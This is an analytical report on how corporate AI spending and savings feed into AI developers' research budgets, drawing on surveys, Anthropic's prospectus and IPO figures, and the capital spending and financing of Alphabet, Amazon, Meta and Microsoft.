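Firms plan to spend more on AI almost regardless of what it has saved them. In Bain's survey, 90 per cent of companies were raising their budgets again, this time for AI agents. According to TechSpot, 85 per cent of companies in Gartner's data plan to spend more next year. McKinsey found that 60 per cent expected to increase their AI investment. Among EY's respondents, 27 per cent devoted a quarter or more of their IT budget to AI, and 52 per cent planned to do so a year later.

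Stated plans are often a poor guide to behaviour. In Tinkoff and colleagues' 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but a year later only 14 per cent said it had. The 552 people who took part in both years showed the same pattern, so the gap wasn't simply due to a change in respondents. Even so, the share expecting cuts rose to 39 per cent in the 2026 survey. Managers who overestimate job cuts will also overestimate savings, because for many firms wages are the largest cost that AI could reduce.

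Firms seem to underestimate how much they will spend on AI. Almost four in ten companies have exceeded their AI budgets, according to Gartner figures reported by TechSpot. Michael Chui of McKinsey offers an explanation in the report by Tinkoff and colleagues. AI developers charge business customers by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. The price per token has fallen, he writes, but the number of tokens that firms use has risen even faster. If the price falls by 40 per cent and use doubles, for example, a firm's bill rises by 20 per cent.

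Economists call it a rebound when a lower price leads people to use more of something. If only the price changed, a firm's bill would rise only if the price elasticity of use were below −1, meaning that halving the price would more than double use. But firms are also giving AI different work. A chatbot may answer a question in a few hundred tokens, whereas a coding agent may read a large part of a program, write changes, run tests and start again. Some of the growth in use would therefore have occurred even at constant prices, and Chui gives no numbers that would separate the two causes. Cheaper tokens have not automatically reduced payments to AI developers, and this matters more than the cause for how savings reach research.

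One in five respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organisation had limited its use of AI because of running costs. Organisations that profit most from AI were about three times as likely as others to report such limits on coding agents, presumably because they use the agents more.

Firms may also pay for AI by buying less of something else. In the same survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product because they could build a replacement with coding agents. The firm saves money, and part of the saving goes to the AI developer as fees. But the software company that lost the sale would have spent some of that money on research, and software publishers spend an unusually large share of their sales revenue on research. Some of the extra money for AI research may therefore come out of other research.

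In late October 2026, Moore (2026), in *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms*, reported an economist's warning that "mainstream corporate America is pulling back on AI spending" and that only technology firms were benefiting so far. McKinsey's respondents had said almost the opposite in May and June. Pharmaceutical companies, insurers and banks were the most likely to expect higher AI investment, although only 57 respondents came from pharmaceutical companies and 42 from insurers. Gartner's more recent figure of 85 per cent also points to growth.

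None of this disproves the warning, because a company can plan a bigger budget in May and cut it in October, and a survey of next year's plans would miss the change. Testing the claim would require data on what the same firms actually paid AI suppliers in successive quarters, with technology companies counted separately. Without such data, it is too early to conclude that adopters outside the technology industry are spending less.

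### Past savings or expected savings

The timing suggests that adopters raise their AI budgets mainly because they expect savings. In the sample of Baslandze and colleagues, AI had barely reduced any firm's costs in 2025, yet mean AI spending was due to rise by about 44 per cent in 2026, and median spending from almost nothing to the $35,000 mentioned earlier. Savings that small can't have paid for these increases. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, about five times the gain they had seen in the previous three. The Star also reports Bain's finding that many executives approve more AI spending based on expected savings.

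Bain also has the best evidence for the opposite view, that past savings pay for a good deal of new AI. Asked how they would fund generative AI and agents, 44 per cent of companies named savings from earlier automation programmes, more than named any other source. But Bain calls this a "circular bet with a structural leak", because companies based the size of their new investments on what the earlier programmes were meant to save. If a programme was meant to save $10 million but saved $6 million, a company that has already promised the full $10 million to AI agents must find the other $4 million elsewhere. The earlier programmes also include older kinds of automation, so little of the $6 million may have come from AI.

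Successful firms plan larger increases in AI spending. More than half of McKinsey's high performers expected to raise their AI investment by at least 10 per cent, compared with 36 per cent of the others. Savings may have led to these plans, but a good result in one year also gives a firm reason to expect another. The sample included only 92 high performers, and they already spent more on AI than the rest, which may be why they gained more.

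A third motive has little to do with savings of either kind. Chui observes that companies increasingly treat chatbots as a normal cost of doing business, much like office software. A firm that buys them for this reason may keep paying even if it never finds a saving, while a firm betting on future returns would stop if the returns disappointed. The surveys don't show how much of today's spending is of this kind.

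A better survey would ask finance chiefs for amounts. It could ask how many dollars AI saved the firm last year, before and after subtracting the cost of the AI, and how the firm divided each $100 of that saving among lower prices, employee pay, owners, AI purchases, its own AI research, other research and everything else. Two more questions would separate the effect of past savings on AI spending from the effect of expected savings: "If AI had saved you nothing last year, how much smaller would this year's AI budget be?" and "If you expected AI to save you nothing over the next three years, how much smaller would this year's AI budget be?"

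Managers may not answer such hypothetical questions accurately, so researchers should repeat the survey a year later and compare firms that missed their savings targets with similar firms that met them. If past savings drive AI budgets, the firms that fell short should increase theirs by less. Bain already reports that companies that met their targets give their agents more autonomy than those that missed them, but it has not published how much each group raised its AI budget.

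## What the accounts of AI developers show

Outsiders can rarely see how AI developers spend their revenue. Anthropic made this easier on 26 October 2026 by publishing its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company files before selling shares to the American public. It added third-quarter results on 2 November. These interim accounts are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, but they are the best evidence of how a developer's research spending changes with its customers' payments.

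### Research spending and revenue

Anthropic doesn't publish what it spends on compute for research. Tom's Hardware estimated it by taking the total compute bill and subtracting the cost of serving paying customers and the highest likely cost of free access to Claude. The last column and the last row of the table are calculated from the other figures.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
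|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14-fold |
| Compute for all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold |
| Free access, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4-fold |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |
| Research compute as a share of revenue | 103% | 36% | |

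Spending on research compute grew fivefold, while its share of revenue fell by almost two thirds. Revenue rose by $15.13 billion and spending on research compute by $4.73 billion, or about 31 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Because the changes are so large, the elasticity of this spending with respect to revenue is estimated from logarithmic changes, as ln 4.9 / ln 14, or about 0.6.

The 31-cent figure excludes researchers' pay, but the rest of the accounts set a rough upper limit on total research spending. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, so Anthropic's operating costs were about $17.0 billion. It spent $2.4 billion of that on serving customers and $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and partners' fees, which leaves $11.4 billion for research and administration. The same calculation for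 the first half of 2025 gives about $2.2 billion. If researchers' pay and administrative costs both grew, as they surely did, research spending rose by between 31 and 61 cents per extra dollar of revenue. The 40 cents in the earlier hypothetical example is within that range.

Another accounting choice makes these rates look lower than they are. Many customers buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keep a fee. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the fee as a marketing cost. Fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion between the two half-years, Hindustan Times reports. Anthropic never had that money available for research, and excluding it raises the 31 cents to 38.

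The research row also combines final training runs, which produce the models that Anthropic sells, with experiments and the staff's own use of Claude. A developer that spends an extra dollar on a larger final run fairly soon has a better product to sell. Experiments may produce a method that improves every later model, or they may produce nothing. Anthropic doesn't publish the split, so its accounts can't show which kind of research its customers' money expands.

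### Why this is only a correlation

Anthropic's earlier accounts are a good reason to doubt that revenue caused the growth in research. In 2023 the company had revenue of $41 million and spent $433 million on compute, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research institute Epoch AI. In 2025 it had revenue of $4.6 billion and spent $7.3 billion on compute, a figure that thezvi quotes from the Wall Street Journal. Between those two years, the ratio of log changes for total compute was again about 0.6. But in both years Anthropic spent more on compute than it received from customers, so investors must have paid for much of it. An elasticity of 0.6 can therefore appear even when customers aren't the main source of money. Better models probably explain part of the growth in both revenue and compute spending, since they attract customers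 as well as investment in the next model.

The time it takes to obtain compute distorts the figures further. Anthropic told investors that it had bought much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. On that schedule, it would have ordered compute for the first half of 2026 between mid-2024 and mid-2025, when its revenue was a small fraction of what it later became. The company must have based those orders on forecasts. Revenue then grew much faster than the supply of chips. Anthropic earned 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Part of the fall in research compute from 103 to 36 per cent of revenue may therefore reflect delivery delays rather than how much Anthropic wanted to spend.

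A rough correction for the delay is to compare each year's revenue with the compute that arrives a year later. In the twelve months to September 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $35 billion, up some $32.5 billion from the previous twelve months, and it spent about $21.7 billion on compute. For the following twelve months it has already committed $70.7 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is an increase of $49 billion, or about $1.50 for each extra dollar of revenue in the year before. Comparing the increases in revenue and total compute over the same year gives 44 cents. The $1.50 can't be a reinvestment rate in the ordinary sense, because it is more than the extra revenue. It shows that Anthropic orders compute for the revenue it expects, and that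 this expectation is based partly on past revenue.

In the short run, customers may take compute away from research. Anthropic says that demand for its models has consistently exceeded the compute it has, and it runs all its work on one shared pool of chips. If a large customer doubles its use of Claude in March, the company can't build new data centres by April. It has to rent extra chips, turn some requests away or delay some experiments. The customer's payments can still pay for more research once new capacity arrives.

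### The third quarter of 2026

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent from the previous quarter, to $17.0 billion, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its compute costs rose faster, reaching $9.86 billion according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. That was more than its compute costs for the whole first half of the year.

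The next table compares changes in revenue and total compute over three periods. All the figures are calculated from the published accounts, which don't give separate quarterly figures for research and service.

| Periods compared | Extra revenue | Extra compute | Extra compute per extra dollar | Ratio of log changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 and of 2026 | $15.1 billion | $6.6 billion | $0.44 | 0.5 |
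| First and second quarters of 2026 | $6.8 billion | $2.2 billion | $0.32 | 0.6 |
| Second and third quarters of 2026 | $5.4 billion | $4.3 billion | $0.80 | 1.5 |

The ratio rose from 0.6 to 1.5 within three months, so it is not a stable feature of the company's behaviour, and a forecast would differ greatly depending on which value it used.

The jump is probably weak evidence about research spending. Anthropic attributes its higher costs mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute bought under long contracts. If the short-term price were 50 per cent higher, for example, the $5.0 billion would buy only as much compute as $3.3 billion under a long contract. The company rents such compute when demand exceeds its own capacity, so much of it presumably went to serving customers. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion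 in Q3* quotes Anthropic as expecting to use still more of it in the near term.

The higher costs also contributed to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. But the third-quarter costs include a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

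### Money earned and money advanced

Cunningham and colleagues judged that outside investment pays for most of what AI laboratories spend. That fits Anthropic's accounts up to 2025, but not its running costs in 2026. Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, whereas a year earlier they had used $2 billion more than they brought in. Customers' payments in those nine months of 2026 were therefore enough to cover the company's cash costs, including research.

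Investors still helped in two less visible ways. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, which uses no cash but reduces existing owners' stake in the company. It also earned more than $1 billion in interest in the first half of the year (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*), on cash that came mostly from investors.

Investors provided much more in November, when Anthropic sold shares in its IPO at $83 each, above its announced range of $70 to $78, as Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. The sale raised $81.3 billion, about $79.4 billion of it for the company and the rest for its founders. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

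Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had also agreed to buy $26 billion of shares privately. News reports differ on whether the $81.3 billion includes this money. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* includes it, while Observer treats it as separate. Observer is probably right, because the 980 million class A shares in the public sale account for the whole $81.3 billion at $83 each. The partners were buying non-voting class N shares, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. If the private purchase was separate, Anthropic raised about $105 billion before fees.

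| | Amount |
|---|---|
| **Earned** | |
| Revenue, January 2023 to September 2026 | $38.3 billion |
| Cash from operations, January to September 2026 | $6.6 billion |
| **Advanced by investors** | |
| Capital raised by 30 June 2026 | $141.1 billion |
| New shares sold to the public, November 2026 | $79.4 billion |
| New shares for business partners, November 2026 | $26.0 billion |
| **Promised to suppliers** | |
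| Purchase commitments and leases, 10 November 2026 | $900.9 billion |
| Part due by 30 September 2027 | $70.7 billion |

The November sales alone raised almost three times as much as Anthropic had received from customers since the start of 2023. Little of this money has gone into research so far. At the end of September the company held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, about the same as in June, although it spent almost $10 billion on compute in between.

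Anthropic wants much more money because of its compute commitments. About $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, or roughly $116 billion a year after the first year. Rzeczpospolita reports that the company's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October. Revenue must therefore keep growing quickly, or investors will have to pay for part of the compute.

Not all of the $900.9 billion is firm. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that when the total stood at $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion of it depended on conditions such as a supplier finding finance, or came with a right to cancel before the agreement took effect. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* identifies another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments that the total leaves out. Many of the largest contracts require payment whether or not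 Anthropic uses the chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast early in 2026 that if you're off by a year in predicting growth, "then you go bankrupt".

Lenders carry some of this risk too. Hindustan Times describes an arrangement in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another of $63 billion in October. Because Anthropic isn't the borrower, the capital it has raised doesn't include this money, even though the money pays for chips that Anthropic may use for research.

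Money earned from customers is hard to separate from money advanced by investors, because revenue also affects how much investors will pay. At the sale price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, roughly 18 times its annualised revenue in October. If that revenue had been $1 billion higher and investors had applied the same multiple, selling the same 7 per cent of the company would have raised about $1.3 billion more. An extra dollar of yearly revenue could therefore bring in more money from investors than from the customer. But if growth disappointed investors, they might also cut the multiple, and Anthropic would lose far more potential funding than the missing revenue.

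This makes the developer's reinvestment rate, d, hard to define as well as to measure. With more than $130 billion in hand, Anthropic wouldn't need to cancel any experiments because of one bad quarter, so losing a dollar of revenue may have almost no immediate effect on its research spending. Over several years, the effect could exceed a dollar if revenue also determines how much investors will advance. The 31 to 61 cents are best understood as an average over a year of extraordinary growth.

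### What is known about OpenAI

OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share sale that it doesn't expect to hold before 2027, so nobody outside the company can draw up the same table for it. Reports of its revenue and projections of how much cash it will use can't be checked against public accounts. Josh You finds that OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year, compared with fourfold at Anthropic. This is consistent with research budgets rising at both companies, but it doesn't show how much of the money came from customers.

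Investors' willingness to pay also seems to matter at OpenAI. 吕 mentions market reports that the company had lowered the target for its next funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation it sought from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. None of these figures comes from an official filing. If they are correct, OpenAI was asking for less in the same month that buyers ordered nearly seven times as many Anthropic shares as were available.

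Comparisons of the two companies' research spending as a share of revenue can mislead if the companies record sales made through cloud companies differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, which keeps $20, and the developer spends $30 on research. A developer that records the full $100 as revenue reports a research share of 30 per cent, while one that records only the $80 it receives reports 37.5 per cent.

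### How much of the value developers collect

Brynjolfsson and others ran an online experiment that asked how much money people would accept to give up chatbots, and the results suggest that the capture share, c, is low for consumers. If a subscriber pays $20 a month, the price of Claude's basic paid plan, and would need $80 to go without a chatbot, the capture share is 25 per cent. For someone who uses only the free version, it is zero. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and a developer that earns little or nothing from many of them can collect very little of the large value it creates.

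But a developer can't raise its price close to $80, because the experiment measures the value of having any chatbot, and a customer who dislikes Anthropic's price can switch to OpenAI, Google or a free model. If a rival's product is worth $70 to the same subscriber and costs $15, she will pay at most $25 for the better one. Competition therefore keeps the capture share low even when AI is very useful, and the share will fall further if rival models become more alike.

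The surveys of American finance chiefs allow a very rough estimate of what businesses pay outside suppliers relative to the revenue they gain from AI. The firms expected to invest about 0.24 per cent of their revenue in AI in 2026, and large firms planned to spend 55 per cent of their AI budgets on subscriptions, services and training. If that split held generally, about 0.13 per cent of revenue would go to outside suppliers. Large firms also expected AI to raise their revenue by 1.83 per cent, so suppliers would collect about 7 cents for each extra dollar of sales.

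An extra dollar of sales is worth less than a dollar to the firm, however, because the firm has to pay for materials and staff. If 20 cents were left after those costs, suppliers would collect about 36 per cent of the gain. A few very large firms also account for most of the spending, while the revenue forecast is an average across firms, and part of the money goes to software companies and trainers that do no frontier research. The estimate is too crude to narrow c much, but it does show that a developer can receive a tiny share of its customers' sales and still collect a considerable share of their profit from AI.

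Anthropic's accounts suggest that its income from research depends mostly on businesses. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers paid at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026 and together provided 74 per cent of revenue. The other 40 million or so customers paid about $230 each on average. Anthropic's research budget therefore depends more on how much businesses save with AI, and how hard they bargain over those savings, than on what consumers would pay to keep their chatbots.

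### Price competition

AI developers have cut prices throughout 2026. Sacra describes OpenAI's price cuts for software developers as aggressive, and Yicai reported that OpenAI halved the price of a new model on the day Anthropic published its prospectus. Anthropic said in September that its Fable 5.1 model had reduced the cost of typical workloads by about 25 per cent compared with Fable 5, in addition to the larger reduction for Opus 5.5 mentioned earlier.

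Price cuts could reduce spending on AI research, since customers are unlikely to put their savings into it. Anthropic estimates that price reductions and discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If 31 to 61 cents of each dollar of revenue goes to research, that would mean $190 million to $370 million less for research in one quarter.

Lower prices can also raise money for research by increasing use. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the same quarter despite the cuts, so greater use must have added about $6 billion. In the first half of the year, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the costs of service, partners and marketing. At that rate, it needed about $900 million of extra sales to make up for the $600 million lost to the cuts. The cuts therefore left more money for research if they caused more than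 about 15 per cent of the growth in use. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher because short-term chips are expensive.

It is unknown whether lower prices caused that much, because Anthropic was also releasing better models and finding new customers. Another reason for doubt is that a company whose customers already want more compute than it has can't serve many new ones just by lowering its price. It needs more chips or more efficient models. If a task takes 40 per cent less compute, the same chips can handle two thirds more tasks, and the price can fall by 40 per cent without reducing what the company earns from each chip. Anthropic said that its September price cuts, partly due to better efficiency, had preserved its margins. Cuts like these have little effect on the money available for research, but a cut made only to keep a customer from leaving reduces it.

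When a customer moves from Anthropic to OpenAI, its money still goes to a company that does frontier research. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. Other customers run open-weight models, which anyone can download, through independent hosting companies. American hosts offer Kimi K3, for example, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. What a customer pays the host may not fund any of the developer's research. Competition from open-weight models therefore seems to threaten research budgets more than competition between the large developers does.

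The evidence so far suggests that lower prices have widened the market. Anthropic's research compute grew fivefold in a year when its models became cheaper for customers, and its annualised revenue rose by another $10 billion in October. The price reductions came to $600 million, far less than the $5.0 billion it spent on short-term compute. But demand exceeded supply during this period, and a developer has little reason to cut prices below cost in those conditions. Competition will provide a harder test of this view once the capacity now on order arrives. If demand then falls short, Anthropic will still have to pay for most of its chips, and it could use the idle ones for research. Lower prices might therefore leave research with more compute for a year or two, until the company runs short of cash or has to sign new contracts.

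## What the accounts of the large technology companies show

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft use AI in their own businesses and also pay for much of the world's AI research and data centres. If savings from AI fund AI research, this should be easiest to see at these companies, because each makes the savings and sets its own research budget. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that the four companies' combined capital spending was more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

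The last column below shows free cash flow, which is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital spending. The figure for Microsoft comes from *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, a report on the Israeli news site ynet.

| | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Change in a year | Plan for 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $220 billion | Negative |
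| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about +30% | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

### Research spending at Alphabet

Alphabet's accounts are the most useful for following research because one entry consists mainly of shared AI research. Its total research spending rose from $49.3 billion in 2024 to $61.1 billion in 2025, according to edgar.tools, a website that compiles company filings. Its capital spending grew much faster, from $52.5 billion to $91.4 billion, according to the blog post *Alphabet Q4 2025 Earnings* (2026). The next table uses figures from Alphabet's second-quarter report to regulators, *Form 10-Q* (2026).

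| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $186.7 billion | $229.7 billion | +$43.0 billion |
| Research spending | $27.4 billion | $35.3 billion | +$7.9 billion |
| Capital spending | $39.6 billion | $80.6 billion | +$41.0 billion |
| Cash from operations | $63.9 billion | $84.9 billion | +$21.0 billion |
| Share buybacks | $28.3 billion | none | −$28.3 billion |
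| New debt minus repayments | $13.0 billion | $51.0 billion | +$38.0 billion |
| Sales of new shares | none | $49.6 billion | +$49.6 billion |

For each extra dollar of revenue, Alphabet's research spending rose by 18 cents and its capital spending by 95 cents. The 18 cents include research unrelated to AI. The entry in Alphabet's accounts that mainly reflects shared AI research rose by $4.8 billion, or 11 cents per extra dollar of revenue. At Anthropic, research spending rose by 31 to 61 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

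These figures leave out most of the cost of the new chips, which counts as research spending only as the chips depreciate. Pay made up $5.3 billion of the $7.9 billion increase in research spending and depreciation only $1.1 billion, so the 18 cents will probably turn out to be too low.

Before research costs, Alphabet kept 47.8 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 50.4 cents in the same period of 2026. That improvement was worth $5.9 billion. If all of it came from AI savings, they would cover three quarters of the rise in research spending but only a seventh of the rise in capital spending. Much of the improvement surely has other causes. Google Cloud, for example, raised its operating margin from 19 to 34 per cent while its sales grew by almost three quarters. But AI may have saved more than $5.9 billion if rising costs elsewhere offset part of the savings.

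In its *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript*, Alphabet says it cut the unit cost of serving Gemini, its main family of models, by 78 per cent over 2025. But ynet reports that by autumn 2026 Alphabet's models were processing almost 32 billion tokens a minute, four times as many as a year before. If both changes applied to the same year and the same models, the total bill would have fallen by only 12 per cent (0.22 × 4 = 0.88), because increased use would have offset most of the saving.

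### Do job cuts pay for AI?

A popular explanation for recent job cuts in the technology industry is that companies are moving money from wages to chips. Meta (2026) reported 66,775 employees at the end of September, almost 12,000 (15 per cent) fewer than a year earlier. Microsoft said it would cut 4,800 jobs and in late October offered voluntary exit packages to up to 60,000 employees. Amazon announced about 14,000 office job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026.

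Amazon's executives have given different reasons for the company's job cuts. In June 2025 Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told staff that he expected AI to shrink the office workforce over the next few years. In October Beth Galetti, who runs human resources, wrote that Amazon was "shifting resources to ensure we're investing in our biggest bets". Two days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now", and blamed too many layers of management. In January 2026 Galetti explained the next round of cuts as "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy".

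These statements mix two claims. If AI does the work of 1,000 people and the company spends their wages on AI research, savings from AI have paid for that research. If the company dismisses 1,000 people because it wants to buy chips, the money comes from ordinary cost-cutting and would be available even if AI saved nothing. Only the first case is part of the economic feedback loop, and Galetti's remark about bets fits the second better.

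In both cases the amounts are small compared with the build-out. If an average post costs a company $350,000 a year, including shares and benefits, cutting 10,000 posts saves $3.5 billion a year, or 2.4 per cent of the $145 billion that Meta may spend on capital in 2026. The $350,000 is an assumption, and the true figure varies a lot between an engineer and a recruiter. To save the full $145 billion, Meta would have to cut about 414,000 posts, six times as many as it has. Severance pay reduces the saving further in the first year, and Amazon (2025) reported such costs in the quarter before its October cuts.

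Alphabet's figures are another reason to doubt that job cuts are an important source of money for data centres. The company reduced its workforce in 2023 and 2024, but its headcount then rose by 7.7 per cent in the year to September 2026, to about 204,760, while its quarterly capital spending more than doubled. Microsoft announced job cuts and increased its capital spending by much less. Four companies are too few for a statistical test, but if job cuts were funding much of the spending, one would expect the companies making cuts to have increased their capital spending more than the others.

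Job cuts could still pay for some AI research. Pay in Alphabet's research departments rose by $5.3 billion in half a year, and a saving of $3.5 billion a year would cover about a third of such an increase. Because the saving recurs, it could instead cover the interest on about $64 billion of debt at 5.5 per cent, the rate Alphabet pays on some of its notes, though not the repayment.

Companies may also cut jobs to protect their profit margins. Without a $9.9 billion legal charge, Meta's operating margin would have been about 35 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, down from 40 per cent a year earlier. At the assumed cost per job, employing 12,000 fewer people adds about $1 billion to profit each quarter, or 1.6 percentage points of margin, which is enough for shareholders to notice. Executives may also hope that cuts persuade investors that the company is watching costs while it spends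 record sums on data centres, but this motive is hard to test.

Meta has been more explicit about moving money between projects. It expects the annual loss at Reality Labs, which makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, to fall from $18–19 billion in 2026 to about $15 billion in 2027 "as we reallocate investment toward other priority areas, primarily AI". Shrinking this one unpopular product line may free as much money as cutting 10,000 jobs.

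### Where the money comes from

Most of the money for the large technology companies' capital spending comes from advertising and cloud computing. In the first half of 2026, Google Services, which earns most of its revenue from search and YouTube advertising, made an operating profit of $80.1 billion, almost exactly the same as Alphabet's capital spending. Google Cloud made another $15.4 billion. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of $45.6 billion in 2025, or 57 per cent of the combined total for the company's three divisions (Amazon's annual results).

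AI does contribute to these profits, though mainly by raising revenue. Meta says its AI investments already bring in substantial extra advertising revenue through better recommendations and more engaged users. Its average price per ad rose by 14 per cent in a year, and the number of ads it showed rose by 10 per cent. Meta doesn't say how much of this is due to AI, and a strong advertising market would have a similar effect. But if Meta's claim is broadly right, its economic feedback loop works through advertising sales and would not show up in a study of its costs.

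Alphabet also stopped buying back its shares. Buybacks had cost it $28.3 billion in the first half of 2025. Stopping them and a $21.0 billion increase in cash from operations together freed $49.3 billion, more than enough to cover the $41.0 billion increase in capital spending. Alphabet now uses money it used to return to shareholders to pay for data centres. This change had a much larger effect on its finances than any plausible saving from job cuts.

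Alphabet raised about $100 billion from lenders and shareholders in the same half-year. Its cash from operations slightly exceeded its capital spending, but it also spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions and $22.1 billion on stakes in private companies. By the third quarter, cash from operations no longer covered capital spending. Alphabet issued another $28.7 billion of debt and sold $12.4 billion of shares in that quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

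Amazon's operations generated $161.4 billion in cash in the twelve months to June 2026, a third more than in the year before, but its free cash flow was −$7.6 billion (Amazon (2026)), down from $11.2 billion in calendar year 2025. Microsoft is in a more comfortable position, but its cash and short-term investments also fell, from $94.6 billion in June 2025 to $78.3 billion in March 2026, while its property and equipment rose by $78 billion (Microsoft (2026)).

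Leases let a company use a data centre without paying for its construction. Meta is paying 20 per cent of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, Fitzgerald reports. Other investors are providing the remaining $33 billion or so, and Meta will pay rent once the buildings are ready in 2028 and 2029. Such deals reduce capital spending now but commit the company to fixed payments later. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) cites Alphabet's latest filing, which lists $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet started and $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September.

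A change in American tax law has also left these companies with more cash. From 2022 they had to deduct domestic research costs over five years. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 let them deduct these costs at once again, along with the full cost of equipment such as chips. Suppose a company buys chips for $100 million and pays the federal tax rate of 21 per cent. Deducting the cost evenly over five years lowers its tax by $4.2 million a year, while deducting it all at once lowers its tax by $21 million in the first year and by nothing afterwards. The total saving is the same, but the company has $16.8 million more in the first year. A company whose purchases grow every year can keep postponing tax in this way. The actual gain was smaller than in this example because the old rules already allowed faster deductions for equipment.

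The effect is easy to miss in reported profits. Meta's tax charge for the third quarter of 2025 was 87 per cent of its profit, because the new law forced it to write down tax credits by about $16 billion. Yet Meta expected the law to reduce the tax it actually pays. The law took effect while companies were adopting AI across their businesses, so treating the growth in their cash flow since 2025 as a saving from AI overestimates the saving. The law is also a poor natural experiment on how companies spend extra cash, because it makes research and chips cheaper as well as giving companies more cash.

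### Circular financing

Circular financing, in which a company funds its own customer, can make a cloud company's accounts look as if customers who gain from AI are paying for its expansion. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI developer, and the developer spends $8 billion of this on renting the cloud company's chips. The cloud company reports $8 billion more revenue. Figures in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) put Google Cloud's operating margin at 36 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. At that margin, the cloud company's profit rises by $2.9 billion. If it then builds more data centres, the money came from the cloud company itself, and no firm that adopted AI has saved anything.

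It is unclear how much cloud revenue arises this way. Alphabet spent $22.1 billion on stakes in private companies in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.3 billion a year earlier, while Google Cloud's revenue grew by $18.9 billion. If the companies had spent all of this money on Google Cloud, it could account for all of the growth. The real share must be lower, because not all of these companies are AI developers, and developers spend their money over several years and with several suppliers. Alphabet has also promised up to $20 billion more to an unnamed private company if it meets certain targets by 2030. One contract that is easier to trace is with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake. It makes up $16.8 billion, or about 3 per cent, of Alphabet's $567.7 billion cloud backlog, the revenue the company expects from signed contracts.

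The investments distort profits even more than revenue. Amazon's net income of $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 included $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mostly from the rising value of its stake in Anthropic. Amazon can't build data centres with this gain unless it sells shares or borrows against them. In the first half of the year, Alphabet recorded $135.9 billion of gains on shares it owned, and then a loss of $8.7 billion in the third quarter.

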